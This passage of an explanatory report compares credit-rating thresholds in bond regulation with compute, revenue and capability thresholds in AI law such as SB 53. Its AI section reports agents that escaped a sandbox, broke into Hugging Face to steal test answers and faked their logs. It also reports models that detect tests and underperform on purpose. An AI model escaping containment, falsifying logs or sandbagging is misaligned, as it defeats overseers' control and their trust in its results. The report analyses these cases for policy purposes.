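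The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued that rules requiring ratings change what the agencies sell. An agency that sells only information has to be accurate, because investors will ignore it if its ratings turn out badly. Once a rule requires a rating, issuers need one even if it tells nobody anything new. The agency then holds what Partnoy called a "regulatory license", and it partly sells access to favourable legal treatment. The SEC's short list of recognised agencies protected that business from competitors. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, made much the same argument in a speech to the SEC, saying that issuers paid for "a license from a government".

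If Partnoy is right, official recognition should change bond prices even when it adds no information, and ratings should become less accurate once the law guarantees demand for them. The evidence for the effect on prices is much stronger.

### The price of legal status

The 1936 ruling is a useful test because it came as a surprise, few loan contracts had rating triggers, and investors still paid for ratings, so issuers could not easily pressure the agencies. Bernstein compared firms that had speculative bonds with firms that had investment-grade bonds in the days around the announcement. Shares in the speculative group lost about 4% relative to the others over six days. Yields on speculative bonds, the return that investors demand, rose by 0.12 to 0.25 percentage points more than yields on investment-grade bonds.

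About a tenth of the firms had bonds on both sides of the threshold, which allowed a comparison within the same company. Yields on these firms' speculative bonds also rose, although with so few firms the result is less certain. Bernstein also compared groups of firms that were all on the same side of the threshold and found no similar fall in share prices. These results are good evidence that the legal rule itself made borrowing more expensive.

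Some firms then changed their behaviour to qualify. Jones & Laughlin Steel had planned to sell $40 million of bonds, but two agencies rated the issue just below the threshold. The company postponed the sale and a month later issued $30 million with a Baa rating. Like a French firm that really stays at 49 employees, it gave something up to reach the favourable side, in this case by borrowing less than it had planned. Bernstein found no bunching just above the investment-grade threshold before 1936, but there is clear bunching there today.

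A more recent natural experiment isolates the value of official recognition. In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), whose ratings investors could already read. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that the yields of companies DBRS had rated then moved towards the level its ratings implied. For each step by which DBRS rated a company above the other agencies, the company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $1.95 million a year on $500 million of debt.

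Legal treatment explains the effect of DBRS's recognition on yields better than a general gain in reputation does. If recognition had moved prices by making investors trust DBRS more, its unfavourable ratings should have raised yields as well, but the effect came mostly from companies that DBRS rated more highly than its rivals did. The effect was also much stronger around the investment-grade threshold.

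### A third opinion as a tiebreaker

Between 2000 and 2008, Moody's and S&P rated almost all large US corporate bonds, and Fitch often supplied a third rating. The most common rule for combining them used the lower of two ratings or the middle one of three. Suppose S&P rates a bond BBB−, just inside investment grade, and Moody's rates it Ba1, one step lower. With only these two ratings, the bond is speculative. If Fitch adds a BBB−, the middle rating is BBB− and the bond becomes investment grade. If Fitch adds a BB, the middle rating is Ba1 and nothing changes. A third rating can therefore help the issuer, and its only downside is the fee.

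In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) compared three reasons an issuer might pay for this extra rating. If the rating gave investors useful information, it should affect yields at every point on the scale. If issuers were shopping (asking for several opinions and using the flattering ones), Fitch's ratings should be higher than the others. If issuers wanted legal certification, the extra rating should matter mainly at the investment-grade threshold.

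The results mostly fit the certification explanation. When a Fitch rating could break a tie at the threshold, yields were about 0.40 percentage points lower if Fitch rated the bond investment grade than if it did not. Away from the threshold, adding a Fitch rating had no detectable effect on yields. Fitch's ratings also added little to default predictions based on Moody's and S&P ratings, while those ratings added a good deal to predictions based on Fitch's. About a quarter of the added Fitch ratings improved the bond's regulatory class.

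There were also signs of ratings shopping, but only near the threshold, where Fitch was more generous than elsewhere on the scale. Investors paid more for a bond when Fitch's rating changed its legal class, but generally not for a higher Fitch rating alone, so they don't seem to have taken its opinions at face value.

This study provides weaker evidence of causation than the DBRS study because companies choose when to hire Fitch. A firm might seek a third rating because it expects good news, and that news could lower its yield. Bongaerts and colleagues reduced this problem by studying changes in yields and modelling when firms added a rating, but they still call it a significant concern. Cantor and Packer, in an earlier study that used 1994 ratings and no bond prices, found no evidence for any of the explanations. Certification is still the most likely explanation, because the later data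 are richer and the estimated effects in the two studies of legal status are similar in size.

Jones & Laughlin borrowed less to cross the threshold, but an issuer with a split rating could cross it by hiring Fitch for another rating, without changing its finances. Getting the extra rating for this purpose is boundary gaming, and the rule for combining ratings made it almost risk-free.

### Did ratings become less accurate?

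Behr and colleagues tested the second part of Partnoy's argument by comparing bonds that Moody's had rated by May 1975 with bonds it rated between July 1975 and the end of 1978. If Moody's standards had stayed the same, bonds with the same grade should have defaulted equally often in both groups.

By the end of 1987, 2.18% of the earlier bonds had defaulted, and the default rate for the later bonds was 4.28 percentage points higher. The gap was somewhat smaller but still significant among bonds with the same rating. The later Baa bonds were also about 19% more likely than the earlier ones to fall to speculative grade, a larger gap than for investment-grade bonds as a whole. This would be expected if Moody's was most generous to companies that would otherwise have missed the threshold.

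The ratings still contained information. A Baa bond was 3.6 times as likely to default as an A bond in the later group, compared with 3.0 times in the earlier group. Moody's seems to have become more lenient overall while still ranking borrowers in the right order.

The main rival explanation is that the agencies' customers had changed. According to a 2002 article in the magazine *Regulation*, cheap photocopying had made it hard to sell manuals to investors, and the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad had made issuers more eager to prove they were sound. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. An agency paid by the companies it rates has a reason to please them, whether or not the law uses its ratings.

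Behr and colleagues used only Moody's ratings because Moody's made its switch five years before the SEC rule. They also repeated the test with false dates in place of 1975 and found no similar decline, which makes a steady downward trend unlikely but doesn't rule out other differences between the groups. The earlier group consisted of bonds already outstanding in May 1975 and the later group of new issues, whose borrowers may have been more exposed to the 1981–82 recession. The two groups of firms looked similar in size, debt and profitability, which reduces this concern. But the study is still a before-and-after comparison around a single event, with no group of bonds that the rule left unaffected.

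Other studies suggest that ratings depend heavily on who pays the agency. S&P's ratings rose to the level of Moody's after S&P began charging issuers. When the SEC recognised Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, the quality of its ratings did not decline. A legal threshold makes a favourable rating valuable, but an agency has more reason to supply one when the issuer that benefits is also its customer. The decline in rating quality after 1975 may have required both legal thresholds and payment by issuers.

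### When an agency stops looking

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how much the legal value of a rating could influence an agency. In the model, the agency decides how much to spend on assessing issuers and which ones to rate highly. Regulation makes highly rated bonds worth more to regulated investors, whatever the bonds' true quality. Investors understand the agency's incentives, so its ratings do not mislead them.

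A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows the main result. Suppose that 60 of 100 issuers are good and 40 are bad. Funding a good issuer creates $10 of value, funding a bad one destroys $20, and the agency must spend $2 per issuer to tell them apart. It can charge up to the value investors expect from a bond.

Without regulation, an agency that assesses every issuer and gives high ratings only to the good ones earns 60 × 10 − 100 × 2 = $400. If it gives every issuer a high rating without assessing them, investors expect to lose $2 on the average bond, so they won't buy and the agency earns nothing.

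If a rule makes each highly rated bond worth an extra y dollars to its buyer, the agency earns 400 + 60y from careful assessment and 100y − 200 from rating everyone highly. The two are equal when y is 15. Above that, the agency earns more by rating every issuer highly without assessing them. Investors know that the ratings are uninformative but still buy, because the legal benefit exceeds the expected loss.

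The agency's behaviour therefore changes abruptly when the legal benefit passes a certain threshold. This threshold also depends on how hard the bonds are to assess. If assessment cost $6 per issuer instead of $2, the agency would stop assessing them at y = 5. The model predicts the worst rating inflation where a high rating brings a large legal benefit and the security is hard to assess.

In the full model, a smaller legal advantage can make ratings either more or less informative, but it always increases the number of highly rated securities. The ratings of ordinary corporate bonds after 1975 look like this milder case, since Moody's kept ranking borrowers correctly. The extreme case is more likely to be found among CDOs.

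### AAA ratings on structured debt

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data from one of the three large rating agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compares the share of each CDO that could be rated AAA under the agency's own model with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

The actual AAA share of the CDO was larger than the model allowed in 84% of cases, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest in the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the smallest AAA share. There, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest share, the agency approved 85.3% and made almost no adjustment. As a result, very different pools of debt ended up with AAA tranches of more similar size than the model would have given them.

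Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience, insurance and other protections could not justify the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. The agency had also departed from its published standards. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met its AAA limit on default risk, and most met only the AA limit. Had the agency made no adjustments and applied its published default limits, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

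Model error could explain much of the damage when these ratings collapsed, because the model alone would have rated large parts of most CDOs AAA. Many analysts assumed that mortgages across the country would not all go bad together, and journalists found a coding mistake in the model Moody's used for a related product. But model error cannot explain the adjustments the agency made after running the model, and the unadjusted results predicted performance better than the final ratings did.

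The intent behind the adjustments is harder to establish. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct, and the SEC's review of more than two million emails from the agencies turned up only a few embarrassing ones. The adjustments were correlated with later downgrades, but analysts may have made them because they honestly thought the model was too strict.

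In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Issuers may have shopped for the most lenient agency and kept only its rating, but issuers of weaker deals might also have hired fewer agencies for other reasons. Benmelech and Dlugosz call the evidence suggestive.

None of this directly shows that legal thresholds caused the inflation of CDO ratings, because Griffin and Tang had no comparable CDOs whose ratings carried no legal weight. Basel II also treated AAA and AA tranches alike, so a bank's capital requirement would have been the same if a tranche had been rated AA instead of AAA. A fall to BBB would have raised the requirement fivefold, from $1.6 million to $8 million on a $100 million holding. The capital rules therefore created a large incentive for the adjustments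 as a whole, but they cannot explain why the agency used AA standards for AAA tranches. The conditions in the prospectuses are a more likely reason, because a deal that missed its target rating might not have gone ahead.

Some economists argue that many buyers knew the ratings were generous. A bank's trading desk or a fund manager could earn a higher yield on a CDO tranche than on other AAA debt while facing the same restrictions, often with other people's money at risk. Opp and colleagues modelled a similar situation, and Bongaerts and colleagues found similar behaviour in corporate bonds, where investors ignored Fitch's optimistic ratings unless they changed a bond's legal class.

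European regulators, by contrast, concluded that many CDO buyers had read AAA as a promise that the product was safe and easy to sell, when the rating covered only credit risk. Probably some buyers misunderstood the ratings, while others knew they were inflated and wanted the legal treatment anyway. The studies above do not show how many there were of each. Clearer ratings would have helped only the first group.

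## How AI developers could game a threshold, and how models slip under it

AI developers would want to stay below a legal threshold because the duties begin above it, whereas bond issuers wanted to be above a rating threshold. Developers also have more control over the outcome than bond issuers do, because they build the model, count the compute and run most of the tests. But a dangerous model can also end up below a threshold without anyone intending it.

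### Telling gaming from drift and measurement error

Suppose a developer reports training a new model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American states' threshold of 10^26, and the model turns out to be as dangerous as others well above it. This could have happened in several ways.

A developer may have planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cut it short after its lawyers mentioned the threshold. The best evidence of such boundary gaming is evidence of intent, such as employee testimony or a training plan that changed after legal advice. Timing can also be evidence. American banks crowded below $10 billion in assets only after the Dodd–Frank Act, and gaming by AI developers should likewise begin when the duties take effect and shrink if lawmakers reduce them.

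Or the developer may not have needed more compute, because better training methods now achieve the same capability with fewer calculations. Compute would then have become a worse proxy for danger. If so, capability at a given amount of compute should be rising for all developers, including those with no duties to avoid, and the trend should have started before the law.

The compute count may also be wrong. If engineers forgot to include some fine-tuning runs, the true total might be 1.1 × 10^26. A second count would reveal the error, as a second test would reveal an error in a capability score. Honest errors should fall on both sides of a threshold, so a developer is probably gaming the threshold if its errors nearly always put its models below it.

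A regulator who sees only the figure of 9 × 10^25 can't tell whether it reflects gaming, drift or measurement error, and each needs a different remedy. Penalties can deter gaming, but they do nothing about drift, which needs a new measure or a new threshold value. Measurement error needs audits and better tests.

### What counts towards the compute total

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a web page about the state's yearly review of SB 53's definitions, explains that a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by stopping the first run at 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adding 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning afterwards.

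The definition of a frontier developer also requires that the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold. The table applies both definitions to some invented cases, on a plain reading of the text.

| Case | Compute counted for the final model | Is it a frontier model? | Who is a frontier developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | That company |
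| One company trains a model with 9 × 10^25, and another adds 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Apparently neither |
| A company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26, then uses 2 × 10^25 to train a small one on its outputs | 2 × 10^25 | No | That company, because of the large model |
| A different company uses 2 × 10^25 to train a small model on the large one's outputs | 2 × 10^25 | No | Only the large model's developer |

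When two companies each contribute part of a model's training compute, the model can cross the threshold even though neither company does. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, by contrast, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the table's second case the modification uses only 22%, but the original developer would already be well above the European threshold of 10^25.

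The small models in the last two rows were made by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists other ways to derive a cheap model from an expensive one, including quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely) and pruning (deleting parts of it). The derived models keep much of the original's behaviour. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording.

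Developers distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run, and they would do it without any law, so a distilled model below the threshold is not by itself a sign of gaming. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so a developer that has trained one very large model can release a distilled version without a new report, even if the small model is nearly as capable. A company that distils someone else's model may have no duties under the law.

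The compute that a model uses to answer questions isn't on California's list either. Newer "reasoning" models use much of their compute at this stage, and a developer can often improve results by letting a model run for longer, with no extra training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that regulators had relied on a steady relationship between a model's capability and the scale of its pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo predicted that as companies found other ways to improve their models, laws built on that relationship, such as those with compute thresholds, would become less effective just as the new methods created new risks.

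### Anthropic's models below 10^26

The best evidence of drift so far is a December 2026 statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

When the Biden administration set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in its 2023 executive order, no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. More than a year later, one of the world's leading developers was building most of its models with less than 10^26. Lawmakers meant the threshold for the most capable models, but some of them now fall below it, which is why some people propose lowering it to 10^25, the EU's threshold.

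Nothing in McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic held its models back. A company gaming the threshold would have little reason to announce how many of its models were below it. Better algorithms also explain the low figures, since compute is expensive and developers want to use less of it regardless of the law. Anthropic gains little legally from having models below the threshold. If at least one of its models is above it, as "most" implies, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, and because its revenue is far above $500 million, it still has to publish and follow a safety framework. The main duty that disappears is publishing a transparency report for each model below the threshold.

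This isn't conclusive, because a company can have better algorithms and also prefer to stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. The compute used for each model would help show whether companies are deliberately staying below it. Several totals just under the threshold would be suspicious, while totals spread widely below it would fit a drift caused by better algorithms.

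The statement supports Caputo's conclusion more than the reason behind it. In early 2025 Caputo saw signs that pretraining was reaching its limits. Better algorithms can weaken a compute threshold even if pretraining is still improving, because they get more out of each calculation.

### Company structure and the revenue threshold

Because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, a large company can't escape the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But a company could stay below the revenue threshold without planning to. The law counts only the previous year's revenue, so a company that jumps from $100 million to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing could stay below the threshold indefinitely, however capable its models were.

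Deliberate gaming is more likely to work through a company that the developer does not control. The developer could license its model to that company, which would then collect most of the sales revenue. Businesses also sign such agreements for ordinary reasons, so a regulator would again need evidence of intent.

Companies can also try to influence the law, as OpenAI did when it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Lobbying is legal, and there are good reasons to exempt smaller companies, but a developer that earns $600 million a year would gain more from a revenue threshold of $1 billion than from any accounting maneuver.

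### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of its own AI models.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, and to get an accurate result it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported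 that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left notes for one another, and that 700 joined the attack.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The text of the law, which the document archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury,
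- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred,
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury,
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the deception clause might have applied. The research organisation METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. One could argue that the exception for tests did not apply, because OpenAI was testing for hacking and not for deception. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't meet it either.

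OpenAI was not gaming the threshold here. It made the incident public when no law required it to, although only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. The law is flawed because it uses harm that has already happened as a proxy for dangerous behaviour, and a model can escape from its developer and attack a stranger's servers without causing much of that harm. The rule also has a cliff. If one person had been injured, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 15 days at most, but as it was, OpenAI did not have to tell the state anything.

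The exception for tests makes sense because regulators want developers to look hard for dangerous behaviour, and a developer that had to report everything it found might look less hard. But thorough testing also created the danger here, because OpenAI had removed the models' filters to measure them properly. An exception could cover what a model does inside a test environment but not what it does after getting out.

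On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law, SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably miss another incident OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

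OpenAI's request could also help it commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive at another company who thinks stricter rules could hinder competitors less able to absorb the cost. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Both motives may be real. In November California published recommendations that go further than OpenAI's request. They include broader incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

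### Capability thresholds and the choice of test

A developer that faces a capability threshold usually chooses the test and decides how hard to try to get the model to perform well. Under the company policies described earlier, the developer usually sets the threshold too.

Testing effort matters because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one. Suppose a test consists of 100 hacking tasks, and the model has an independent 5% chance of solving each task on each attempt. The chance that it solves a task at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, so it will solve about 5 tasks with one attempt at each, about 40 with ten, and about 64 with twenty. Whether it crosses a threshold of 50 therefore depends on the number of attempts.

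A test could reasonably allow a model one attempt at a hacking task or twenty. A hacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked may try twenty times, while one whose first failure would raise an alarm gets a single chance. A developer that wants a low score can therefore choose a limited test and defend the choice honestly. An independent tester can reveal an understated score by testing the same model more thoroughly. If the score rises a lot, the first result was too low, though this alone doesn't show whether the developer intended it.

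Developers who want to stay under a threshold also have a reason to want high scores, because they sell capability. Programming and hacking skills overlap, so a model that is excellent at programming but reportedly poor at hacking would attract suspicion. Bond issuers had no such conflict, because a higher rating was always better for them.

Companies don't always try to stay below their own thresholds. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place. But OpenAI's announcement came less than a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, when the company was under unusual public scrutiny.

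A company that writes its own policy can also change it, so it has less need to manipulate a test. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits. A company's policy history may therefore be as useful as its test results for detecting gaming.

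### When safeguards lower the score

Some low scores are a side effect of safety measures. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers, programs that screen each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and AI engineering. When a classifier flagged a prompt, the system either refused to answer or passed the prompt to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that independent testers then had to decide how to count those prompts.

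Vals AI, a benchmarking company, published scores calculated both ways. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused. Counting each refusal as a failure lowered the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% because most of its questions are on other subjects. In biology and cybersecurity, the refusal rate was close to 100%.

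A dangerous-capability test of the public version would measure almost nothing in subjects like these, which lawmakers care most about. The fall of nearly 38 points in the science score is also about five times the 7.5-point gap that made stopping worthwhile in the worked example above. Anthropic built the classifiers to prevent misuse, and they may do that well. But if a law used the public version's score, a developer could get below the threshold by adding filters without changing the underlying capability.

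Lawmakers would have to decide whether the threshold applies to a model's score with safeguards or without them. The score with safeguards describes what an ordinary user can do with the model, but the developer can change it at any time by adjusting the filters. The score without safeguards describes what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past the filters. This score is the better one to use for the worst dangers, but only the developer, or testers it gives access to, can produce it.

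Anthropic's safeguards also reduced outside testing. The company required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because doing so would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic.

### Models that recognise tests

The model can also distort a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, the results don't show how it will behave with users.

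Deliberate underperformance by models is a more direct problem for thresholds. In late 2024 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that several leading models gave wrong answers on purpose in a simple arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill. In effect, the models stayed below a threshold that their developers had set. The experiment was artificial, and the researchers had put the information about consequences where the models would find it. It shows that some models can underperform on purpose, but gives little evidence of how often they do so in ordinary evaluations.

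The Hugging Face attack distorted a test in the opposite direction. The agents carried out the attack to get the answers, so their scores would have overstated how many of the test's problems they could solve. Yet the theft was better evidence of hacking ability than the test could have provided.

A model that scores low on purpose is hard to fit into the categories above. To a regulator, the low score looks like measurement error, but the error consistently pushes the score down, so averaging repeated tests won't remove it. It isn't gaming by the developer either, which may be as misled as everyone else. Legal penalties for cheating assume that someone at the company intended to cheat, which may not be true here. Investigators would look for a gap between the model's results on closely related tasks, or between its behaviour in tests and in real use.

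### Perplexity as a shared limit

If compute has drifted from capability and test scores are unreliable, developers might agree on another measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text.

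A model's loss on a fragment of text is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that fragment of coming next. The model's overall loss, L, is the average over many fragments, and its perplexity is e^L. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%, and perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

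Each company would adopt common limits and would not pass one until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limit would be a minimum loss, because a lower loss means a stronger model. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although the figures help its competitors.

Perplexity would fix part of the problem that McCandlish described. A better algorithm that produces a better predictor from the same compute lowers the loss without changing the compute total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who for this reason called perplexity a much better guide than compute alone.

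On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

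Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the companies' figures aren't comparable. A company close to the limit could easily report a higher loss for the same model by switching to a harder sample, since unusual code is harder to predict than repetitive code. Outsiders couldn't check without seeing the code. A common test text would make the figures comparable, but developers would have to keep it out of their training data, because a model predicts a text better if it has already seen it.

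The objection about missing capability is stronger, because it holds even if everyone is honest. Kaplan's figures give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet o1 scores 142.5 on a general capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. The difference came from training after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, posted on 30 November, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

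Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under such a limit, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else, and progress might slow by less than half. Kaplan also expects a shift towards reinforcement learning and warns that it "may be a more dangerous path". It would be hard to tell whether a company that did this was gaming the limit or just doing the research that was still allowed.

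Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposed limits as based on loss "and other measurements", so his objections apply most strongly to a simpler rule, based on loss alone, that a legislature might copy from the proposal. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays include no outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

### Has any developer deliberately stopped below a legal threshold?

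As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that an AI developer deliberately kept a model or its own revenue below a legal threshold. The cases in this section have other explanations. Anthropic's low compute totals are consistent with better algorithms, the Hugging Face attack fell outside a badly written definition, and Claude Fable 5's low scores came from its safeguards.

The leading developers may have little to gain from staying under a threshold. A company above both of California's thresholds avoids one transparency report by keeping its next model under 10^26 FLOP. The EU's duties are heavier, but its compute threshold is so low that a developer would have to give up a lot of capability to stay under it.

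The lack of evidence of gaming is weak support for the view that nobody is doing it, because most of the proof would be inside the companies. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to records covering only 18 days, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The California Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the law covers.

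A threshold matters most to a company planning its first model above 10^26 FLOP or approaching $500 million in revenue. The disclosures so far come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose revenues are far above that.

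## Herd behaviour when everyone uses the same line

Herding occurs when many actors do the same thing at the same time because they respond to the same signal. Wheat farmers who all harvest in the same week are not herding if each has looked at their own field and found it ripe. A single developer can game a threshold, but herding takes many organisations and can happen even if all of them are honest.

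Investors may herd around a credit rating for three reasons. A rule may force them to act alike. For example, a fund whose charter bans speculative bonds has to sell a bond that is downgraded to speculative, whatever its manager thinks of the borrower. Managers without such a rule may still sell because they all trust the rating. Others may sell because their rivals are selling and they don't want to be the only one still holding the bond if the borrower defaults.

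In its 2010 principles, the Financial Stability Board named writing credit ratings into regulation as a cause of herding. Forced selling is the easiest of the three causes to test, because the actors under the most pressure from the rule should sell the most.

### Forced selling by insurers

American insurers hold between a third and 40% of investment-grade corporate bonds. When a bond falls below investment grade, every insurer that owns it needs more capital to back it. An insurer with spare capital can keep the bond, but one close to its minimum may have to sell. The obvious buyers are other insurers, but they face the same capital charge, so the rule that pushes some insurers to sell also discourages others from buying. Sellers may then have to accept less than the bond's future payments are worth given the risk of default, which is known as a fire sale. The price should recover as other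 investors gradually arrive.

Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, tested this account on 1,179 bonds that lost investment grade between 2001 and 2005, nearly all of which had been within two steps of the line. They had data on insurers' trades and holdings, and on each insurer's spare capital.

Nobody can observe a bond's fundamental value directly, so researchers inferred it from later prices. A price that falls because of bad news should stay down, while one that falls because insurers sold in a hurry should bounce back. The researchers measured how far each bond's price moved beyond what changes in interest rates, corporate bond spreads, the stock market and trading costs would predict.

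Losses are measured from 20 weeks before a bond's downgrade to below investment grade. Two weeks before the downgrade, the median bond had already lost about 10%, probably because many investors saw it coming. The loss stayed near that level until about four weeks after the downgrade, then shrank to about 2% by week 20. An investor who bought in the first five weeks after the downgrade and sold in weeks 16 to 20 made about 6%. Bonds downgraded to BBB−, which is just inside investment grade, lost less than 4% and did not recover, as would be expected from bad news alone.

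Insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell, which links the sales to the rule. In the first five weeks after the downgrade, bonds whose holders had less spare capital stood 14.1% below the same starting point, against 7.9% for bonds held by stronger insurers. But most insurers didn't rush to sell. On average, a holder had about a 7% chance of selling within five weeks, and insurers' share of a typical issue fell from 31% to 23% over two quarters.

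### Was it the rule or the news?

Ambrose, Cai and Helwege argued in *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* (2010) that bad news explained most of the fall in price of "fallen angels", bonds that have lost investment grade. The rules that push insurers to sell these bonds affect the bonds far more than the company's shares. If the shares barely moved in the three days around the downgrade, investors had probably learned nothing new, but insurers were still under pressure to sell the bond.

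Insurers sold fallen angels almost four times as often as comparable speculative bonds, so dealers had a lot to absorb. Even so, bonds whose companies' shares had not reacted fell by only 1.3% relative to the market, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bonds whose companies' shares had dropped fell by 11.7%. Ambrose and colleagues think dealers demanded no discount because insurers tended to wait for the official downgrade, so dealers could see that a rule had prompted the sale and that the seller had no secret bad news.

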